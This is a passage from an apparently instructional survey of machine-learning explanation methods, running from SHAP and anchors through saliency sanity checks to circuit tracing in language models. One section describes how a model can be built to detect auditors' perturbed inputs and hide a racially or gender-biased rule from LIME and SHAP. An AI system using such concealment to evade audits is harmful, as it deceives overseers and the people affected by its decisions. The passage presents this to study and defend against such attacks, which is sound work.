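LIME uses closeness weights chosen by judgment. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes deriving the weights from properties that an explanation should have. Its method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

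Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the expected output when only the features in S are known. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is how much the expected output changes when one learns feature i after learning S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when S contains one.

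If all eight types of applicant are equally common, v(S) for applicant (1,0,0) is the share of approvals among applicants with the same values for the features in S.

| Features known about (1,0,0) | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Income | 3/4 |
| Debt | 1/4 |
| Account | 1/4 |
| Income and debt | 1/2 |
| Income and account | 1/2 |
| Debt and account | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

The share of income is then

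1/3 × (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 5/24.

The same calculation gives −7/24 for debt and −7/24 for the account. The three shares add up to −3/8, which is the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the average of 3/8.

Income has a positive share even though losing it would not change the decision. The shares compare this applicant with an average applicant, and because many applicants lack a stable income, learning that this one has it raises the expected output. If v(S) instead fills in the unknown features from the approved applicant (1,1,1), income's share is 0 and the other two shares are −1/2 each.

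Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit among the features has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing feature gets nothing (missingness), and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). But the proof assumes a definition of what it means for a feature to be unknown.

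That choice matters when features are correlated. In the earlier example, the model ignores the debit card, but the card always goes with an account. If v(S) averages over real applicants who match the known features, learning about the card reveals as much as learning about the account, so the two get equal shares. If v(S) fills in unknown features independently, the card correctly gets no share, since the model ignores it, but the calculation has to query the model about applicants who can't exist, such as one with a card and no account. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first method and often approximate it by the second, which is easier to compute.

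They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. With M features, a combination that keeps s of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the fit must be exact when nothing is known and when everything is. For the lender, the other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 again. These weights also show that SHAP is local in a rather loose sense. A combination that keeps only one of the applicant's features counts as much as one that keeps all but one.

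### Anchors

A list of weights doesn't show a user which other cases it applies to. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, addresses this by explaining an output with an if-then rule that is nearly always enough to produce it. *MAnchors* (2025) defines a rule's precision as the proportion of perturbed inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original, and its coverage as the size of the region of inputs that satisfies it. It defines the anchor as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision. This condition is probabilistic because the algorithm estimates precision from samples.

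The table gives some candidates for applicant (1,0,0), counting each type of applicant once.

| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| High debt | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| No account | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| High debt and no account | 1 | 1/4 |

With a threshold of 95%, the anchor is "high debt and no account". It applies only to applicants in that group, so it avoids the narrow weighted sum's errors on (0,1,0) and (1,1,1).

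An anchor gives a sufficient reason for an outcome, but there may be others. For applicant (0,0,0), the rule "no stable income" is as precise as the rule "high debt and no account" and covers twice as many applicants, so it becomes the anchor. If the applicant finds a steady job, the lender will still refuse them because they have high debt and no account.

Lower thresholds can also produce conflicting explanations. At 70%, "high debt" is precise enough to explain why the lender refused (1,0,0), and "stable income" is precise enough to explain why it approved (1,0,1). But both applicants have a stable income and high debt, so each satisfies both the rule for refusal and the rule for approval. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the original anchor experiments on income, reoffending and loan data and found such conflicts in every case. Anchors for logistic regression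 models conflicted most.

### Counterfactuals

A refused applicant may care less about the reasons than about what would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues propose telling them directly, for example that their income of £30,000 was too low and that £45,000 would have got them the loan. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the output would have been different if certain features had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal one changes as little as possible. To find it, they look for an altered input x′ that minimises

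λ × (b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Counterfactuals clearly answer a question about one outcome, but Definition 2 as written excludes them because they involve no readable predictor. They avoid the problem of a surrogate that disagrees with the model, because anyone who can query the model can check the altered case.

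Applicant (1,0,0) would have got the loan with low debt or with an account, and these two counterfactuals are equally close. Opening an account might take a day and paying off debts several years, so it matters which one the lender mentions. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals. A lender that mentioned only the debt would be telling the truth but concealing that it favours existing customers. Wachter and colleagues similarly point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

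The choice of distance affects the explanation here much as the choice of neighbourhood does in LIME. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For one strong student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, an unadjusted distance led to an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. When they adjusted the distance for how much each feature normally varies, the answer for the same network was 3.5 and 33.1, which a student could actually have.

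### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

An auditor can use invented applicants to expose a false explanation, such as the debit card rule, only if the model treats them like real applicants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could build a model that treats the two differently.

Their construction combines a biased rule, a harmless rule that uses unrelated features, and a detector they trained to tell real records from perturbed copies. If the detector classes an input as real, the biased rule produces the output. Otherwise, the harmless rule does. LIME and SHAP base their explanations largely on perturbed inputs, so they mostly describe the harmless rule.

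The researchers tested the construction on data about defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. The biased rules used only race or, for the loans, only gender. The table shows how often the attack moved that feature out of first place when the harmless rule used one feature. It also shows how often the disguised model built to mislead SHAP still gave the biased rule's output on new real cases.

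| Dataset | Moved from first place in LIME | Moved from first place in SHAP | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to mislead LIME followed the biased rule on every new case, so those attacks changed none of the company's decisions in these cases. Misleading SHAP was harder. On the communities data, the attack hid race completely, but the model did not follow the racist rule in a quarter of real cases. When the harmless rule used two features, the attack kept race from ranking as the most important feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one stands out.

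Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood didn't stop the attack, which failed only when the detector could no longer tell perturbed records from real ones. This suggests that more realistic perturbations would be a better defence. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this specific attack. As with fairwashing, an auditor can avoid the problem by comparing outcomes across groups directly, but here the comparison has to use real cases.

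### When explanations disagree

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Four sets of numbers now describe the lender's refusal of applicant (1,0,0).

| Method | Income | Low debt | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all eight applicants | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Weighted sum, four nearest applicants | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, compared with the average | 5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |
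| Shapley values, compared with (1,1,1) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The two values for low debt do not conflict, although a program that compared their signs would count them as opposed. The weight of 1 means that gaining low debt would raise the output, and the share of −7/24 means that not having it lowered the output. The difference in income's position is real and comes from comparing the applicant with different people.

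Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but hardly at all about the exact numbers. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position.

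They then compared six methods on four datasets, two of them tabular, one of news text and one of images. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They drew enough samples for each explanation to become stable, so random variation can't account for much of the disagreement.

On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on news text, where each word is a feature. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words appeared in the same place in both lists (a rank agreement below 0.1). On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.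 Methods seem to agree more when features are fewer and larger, though image patches may simply be easier to rank.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, often because of its theory or because they thought it suited tabular data. About a third of the reasons given were that an explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a risky test, since an explanation that reveals a model's strange behaviour should look strange too. The abstract's most striking claim, that practitioners have no principled way to resolve disagreements, rests on less evidence. Of the 14 people who responded, 12 (86%) used a personal rule of thumb or didn't know what to do.

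Later work has mostly tried to explain the disagreement or reduce it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of it to unstated choices in the methods, such as what an absent feature means and which neighbourhood counts as local. They propose a checklist for reporting these choices. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that changing the settings of a single method can change the result, so the checklist would help even users who stick to one method.

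*GRANITE* (2026) searches for regions of inputs where explanations agree. In the lender's case, stable income is an obvious feature to split on. The model rejects everyone without a stable income, so every method would assign zero to all three features within that group.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes the more drastic approach of training the model itself so that different explainers agree about it more often. This makes the explanations more convenient, but agreement is weak evidence that they are faithful, since two methods can make the same mistake. For example, LIME and SHAP could agree closely about Slack and colleagues' disguised models if both reported the harmless rule.

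Explanations of the same prediction can differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features was different. If sex is in the top three for only one model, only an audit of that model would flag possible discrimination, even though both models gave the person the same prediction.

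## Explaining the processing that turns an input into an output

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't show which steps the model took in between. Gilpin and colleagues have a class that appears to be meant for those steps. They sort explanations of deep networks into three classes:

- A processing explanation answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" They compare it to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps that the program ran on one input.
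- A representation explanation describes what information the network contains. They compare it to explaining a program's internal data structures, where the program keeps the information it works on.
- An explanation-producing system is a network whose designers built it to be easier to explain. Some of these networks use attention, some keep separate properties of the input in separate internal dimensions, and some write a sentence that gives a reason for the answer.

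A written explanation may not describe how the network reached its decision. Gilpin and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about pictures and writes its explanation only after the network has chosen an answer. They warn that an unfaithful system could give a reasonable explanation for a decision it reached by unreasonable rules.

### Imitating the output or tracing the steps

Most of the methods that Gilpin and colleagues put in this class don't follow the network's own steps, although the comparison with an execution trace suggests that a processing explanation should. The class contains proxy models such as LIME, decision trees, automatically extracted rules, and salience maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to the output. Gilpin and colleagues later write that such systems "emulate" the processing, and that the explanations are "admittedly non-representative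 of the underlying decision processes". The stated purpose of these explanations is to give some justification for an output and so build trust in the system.

Explaining "processing" can mean imitating the link between inputs and outputs, or tracing the computation that produces it. Gilpin and colleagues don't choose between these meanings, probably because a full trace of a large network is useless to a person. They see the main problem as reducing billions of operations to something readable, either with a proxy that behaves similarly or with a salience map that highlights the most relevant part of the computation. In practice, most salience maps highlight pixels or words, which are parts of the input rather than of the computation.

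They describe a trade-off between interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system in terms that its users understand, so an explanation can be interpretable to an engineer but not to an applicant. It is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The lender's rule A (approve anyone with a stable income) is easier to read than the full rule but less complete. With three features, the full rule is only a few words longer, but a complete explanation of a network like ResNet is unreadable.

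Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method across the full range of its explanations, from the simplest to the most complete, and they want systems to offer more detail to users who ask. They also consider it unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits users can't understand.

Their term "completeness" is ambiguous in the same way as "processing". They define it by how well people can anticipate behaviour, but their example of a perfectly complete explanation is a list of all the network's operations and parameters. The lender's full rule fits the definition because it lets people anticipate every decision, but it doesn't describe any operations.

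### Two circuits for one rule

The lender could build its rule in more than one way:

- Circuit A computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3).
- Circuit B computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3).

Both circuits give the right output for all eight applicants, unlike rules A and B in the earlier sections. Any explanation based only on those inputs and outputs, including the Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals worked out earlier, is therefore the same for both circuits.

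The difference appears when someone changes a value inside the circuit. Both circuits refuse applicant (0,0,0). If circuit A's inner OR is forced to output 1, the applicant is still refused, because the final AND also requires a stable income. If either of circuit B's inner ANDs is forced to output 1, the applicant is approved, because B checks income only inside those ANDs and its final OR needs only one of them to be 1.

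| Change inside the circuit | Decision on (0,0,0) | Applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| None, in either circuit | refuse | 3 of 8 |
| A: inner OR forced to 1 | refuse | 4 of 8 |
| A: inner OR forced to 0 | refuse | 0 of 8 |
| B: one inner AND forced to 1 | approve | 8 of 8 |
| B: one inner AND forced to 0 | refuse | 2 of 8 |

### Whether an explanation should tell the circuits apart

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that feature attributions should not depend on a network's internal workings. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They reason that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. They also note that a network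 often has more parameters than it needs, so training can arrive at different parameter values that compute the same function, depending for example on the random starting point. If the attributions for these networks differed, they would reflect chance differences in training. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that attributions without this property may carry information about the network's architecture.

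This is persuasive for applicant (1,0,0), who has the same two ways to get a loan with either circuit. But an engineer maintaining the system needs to know which circuit the lender uses. If an inner gate fails and always outputs 1, circuit A still refuses everyone without a stable income, while circuit B approves everyone.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for explanations that make this distinction. They use "behavioural faithfulness" to mean fidelity, or agreement with the model's outputs. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's, layer by layer. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Circuits A and B have the same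 goal but different algorithms, so an account of A is behaviourally faithful to B without being explanatorily faithful to it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sundararajan and colleagues study how to assign credit to input features, and they acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network". Someone can accept implementation invariance for attributions and still want a separate explanation of the steps that turn an input into an output.

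A harder problem for the tracing view is deciding which internal differences count. Suppose an engineer doubles every value that one layer passes on and halves the weights that receive them. Those values change, but few people would say that the network now uses a different algorithm. Such rewrites can still affect measurements. In one test in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), a statistical procedure that selects the number of components in a model's activations (its internal values) gave a different number in 1,141 of 1,200 cases after a rewrite that left the model's function unchanged. The procedure is partly random, but in all 12 combinations of model and subject area, rewriting the model changed the result more often than rerunning the procedure did. Requiring a layer-by-layer match is therefore too strict unless the match allows for rewrites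 of this kind.

### What salience methods take from inside the network

Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides one part of the input at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. For the lender, hiding a feature could mean setting it to 0. Applicant (1,1,1) then loses the loan if the lender hides their income, but keeps it if the lender hides either their low debt or their account, because the other remains. Occlusion would attribute the approval entirely to income, although the applicant also needs one of the other two features. Hiding features in pairs would reveal this but requires more runs.

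Gradients usually take much less computation for images, because backpropagation calculates the output's sensitivity to every pixel in a single pass from the output back to the input. That pass uses the network's weights and activations, but as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the chain rule guarantees that the result depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same gradients, however different their layers are.

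Gradients can miss features that clearly matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for an output that depends entirely on it.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The share of feature i is

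(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives x a share of 1, which is correct. The shares always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but it has little to do with completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense.

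The result depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this for the function x1 × x2 at the point (1,1). With a baseline of (0,0), each feature gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1,0), the second feature gets 1 and the first gets 0, because the first doesn't change along the line from the baseline to the point.

Integrated gradients also depend on inputs that may not exist. To calculate gradients for the two circuits, we need to extend them to fractions, for instance by replacing "p AND q" with pq and "p OR q" with p + q − pq. Circuit A becomes x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3), and circuit B becomes x1x2 + x1x3 − x1²x2x3. They still agree on all eight applicants but can differ when x1 is a fraction. Along the line from the baseline (0,0,0) to applicant (1,1,1), all three features equal α. The gradient for income is 2α − α² in circuit A, which averages 2/3, and 2α − 2α³ in circuit B, which averages 1/2.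 The other two features share the rest equally.

| Method for applicant (1,1,1) | Income | Low debt | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, circuit A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Integrated gradients, circuit B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values compared with (0,0,0), either circuit | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two extended functions differ on some inputs. But the difference comes entirely from inputs that describe applicants with a fraction of a stable income, which no real applicant has.

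Explaining an output in terms of inputs can still help someone find a fault inside a network. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule got identical shares of the prediction although they had different neighbours. This led them to discover that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so the network couldn't distinguish atoms of the same type that had the same number of each kind of bond.

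Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes more direct use of the internals. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, so that each unit divides its share among the units that feed it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give the basic rule, which in simpler notation is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aᵢ is the value unit i passes on, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j. The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j. The method is designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

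LRP can give different attributions for networks with the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so the two functions are equal. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both output 1. In f, the final unit receives 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. If the constant gets no relevance, the shares for x1 and x2 are 3/2 and −1/2. In g, the network subtracts the constant earlier, so the final unit receives 2 and −1, and the shares are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0,0) give 3/2 and −1/2 for both networks.

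Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. Someone who wants a trace might welcome the sensitivity to internal steps, but LRP usually outputs only one number per input feature. An engineer could not tell from the shares 2 and −1 where the network subtracts the constant.

| Method | What it uses | Same result for equal functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs for inputs with parts hidden | Yes |
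| Gradient | Rate of change of the output at the input | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Rates of change between baseline and input | Yes |
| LRP | Weights and activations in each layer | Not always |

### Checking whether the maps depend on the network

A saliency map can look convincing without revealing much about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, either progressively from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in either test can't be explaining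 what the network learned.

They ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It modifies the gradient by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the ReLU units, and produces sharp, attractive maps. In the parameter test, these maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks outlines without a trained model.

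Integrated gradients had a mixed result. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network. The maps from before and after also ranked the pixels similarly if the researchers ignored whether each pixel's share was positive or negative. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

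In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already criticised how an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), treated signs. They also noted that the digit images are nearly 80% black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a share of zero whatever the network does, and so many shared zeros make any two maps look alike. When they ignored signs but counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation between the maps of a trained and a randomised network settled at about 0.4, roughly what you get by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. They agreed, however, that maps need more careful design, since people look at the picture and not the numbers.

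Much of the remaining similarity comes from the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) in the formula, which copies the image into its own explanation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this factor for Inception, which roughly halved the similarity score. For a language model that classified sentiment, the maps became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the factor, so a method's result on photographs may not apply to text.

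Other methods share the failure of guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including several versions of LRP, and found that only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the weights of the later layers. They proved why for some versions of LRP, which pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes every starting vector towards the same direction. For example, suppose each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, (1,0) has become (14,13) and (0,1) has become (13,14). The output class sets the starting vector, so the choice of class makes almost no difference to the map. For a picture of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

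This is a serious fault in an explanation of why the network output "cat". But it doesn't affect LRP's basic rule, which gives the same result as the gradient times the input in common ReLU networks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also offers a fix, which makes the possible labels compete for each pixel. With this change, both LRP and the gradient times the input pass the tests.

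Other critics argue that a method can fail a sanity check for reasons unrelated to its quality. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a correct map for an untrained network may highlight it. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. With both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, the maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for an untrained network highlighted both photographs.

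Their evidence consists mostly of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. It doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues, because the trained and untrained networks differ in every layer, so the early layers could change the maps even if the last ones have no effect. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes from Yona and Greenfeld's work that a method's failure of the test on one task does not show that it ignores the weights in general.

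The tests are even less suitable for ranking methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that a map of random noise scores extremely well because it has nothing in common with any other map. They also found that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should mark the grass as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, reversing their order in the randomisation test. But altered images can look unlike anything in the training data,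 and the output may change for that reason alone, as Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out in 2017.

Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a method passes the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model "sees". Binder and colleagues' noise maps would also have passed, so passing rules out only one kind of failure.

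Passing the weight randomisation test also doesn't show that a method traces the computation. Randomising the weights changes the network's outputs as well as its steps, so a method that depends only on the outputs can pass. A test for tracing would need pairs of networks like circuits A and B, which produce the same outputs through different steps.

### Explaining what a network represents

A representation explanation describes what part of a network stands for across many inputs. Gilpin and colleagues group these explanations by the size of the part, which can be a layer, a single unit or a direction (a particular combination of units). Studying these parts is more manageable than studying every operation, because ResNet's billions of operations are organized into only about 100 layers.

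A concept activation vector is an example of a direction. To find one for "striped", a researcher runs the network on pictures with and without stripes, records the activations in one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

According to Gilpin and colleagues, the vector's inventors tested the approach by training several versions of a network on pictures with the class name written over them, and varying how often the name was correct. Some versions came to rely on the text and others on the picture. A faithful vector for the text should be strongly active in the versions that rely on it and weakly active in the others.

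The lender's circuits show how this differs from explaining one output. Circuit A's inner OR represents "low debt or an account". Circuit B has no such unit, and nobody could recover this information from its inner ANDs, because both output 0 for applicants (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), although only the first has low debt. The two circuits therefore contain different information about applicants whom they treat identically. But knowing that circuit A represents "low debt or an account" doesn't explain why it refused (0,1,0). Its inner OR outputs 1 for this applicant, and the refusal comes from the missing income.

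A network can also contain information that it never uses. Suppose circuit A had an extra unit that copied the debit card field but had no outgoing connections. A researcher could read the field perfectly from this unit, but the unit would have no effect on any decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions, based on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property.

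The debit card unit fails the second condition, but circuit A's inner OR meets all three. Its output is 1 exactly when the applicant has low debt or an account, and forcing it to 0 makes the circuit refuse everyone. To make the OR misrepresent applicant (1,0,0), a researcher can copy in its value from applicant (1,0,1). The circuit then approves (1,0,0) as if they had an account. Since changing the OR's output was enough to reverse the decision, the copy also helps to explain the original refusal by tracing it to that step.

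## Tracing the computation inside language models

Copying a value from one run of circuit A into another, as in the last example, is a simple case of activation patching. To apply it to a language model, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", then reruns the first prompt with one internal value copied from the second run. If the model now rates "is" as more likely than "are", that value carries information about whether the subject is plural, and the model uses that information.

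### Scoring a circuit

Each patch needs a new run, so patching every part of a large model takes a lot of computation. Researchers often use gradients to estimate which parts matter, then patch only those. They are usually looking for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that accounts for some behaviour.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out two common scores for a circuit C. They express the behaviour as a number m, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", averaged over test sentences. To test the circuit they use mean ablation, which sets every part outside it to that part's average value over a dataset. The scores are

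faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. Suppose the intact model prefers "are" by 5 points, and the fully ablated one by 1. If the circuit alone prefers it by 4.6 and the rest of the model without the circuit by 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is the good one.

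The second score, completeness, detects circuits that leave out a backup. The lender's circuit B approves applicant (1,1,1) because both of its inner ANDs output 1. If we propose just one of these ANDs as the circuit, and ablate parts by setting them to 0, its faithfulness is a perfect 1 because that AND is enough for approval. But its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because the other AND still produces an approval when the proposed one is ablated.

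Circuit faithfulness compares outputs, so despite its name it is closer to fidelity. However, a circuit consists of the model's own parts, unlike a surrogate. The faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that seemingly insignificant changes to that method can alter the score considerably.

### Replacing the MLP layers

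Researchers can know which parts of a model matter without knowing what those parts represent. Language models mostly alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token with large numbers of neurons. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common theory is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes circuits hard to find. An interpretable concept usually combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that includes them all is too big to study.

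Their solution is a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder has many more units than the layer has neurons, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. Researchers call these units features, a different use of the word from input features such as the columns of an applicant's record.

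Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. In simplified notation, the features at layer l and the predicted output of that layer's MLP are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) × x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) × a(1) + … + D(l→l) × a(l).

Here x(l) is the model's state at layer l, E and D are the transcoder's learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty for active features.

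Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers creates a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

That 50% is much lower than the 86% to 96% fidelity of TREPAN's trees, but choosing the same token from a whole vocabulary is much harder than agreeing on a yes/no label. Ameisen and colleagues also excluded easy cases by testing only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in their best-known examples. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with an error of 11.5% for the research model.

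### Error terms

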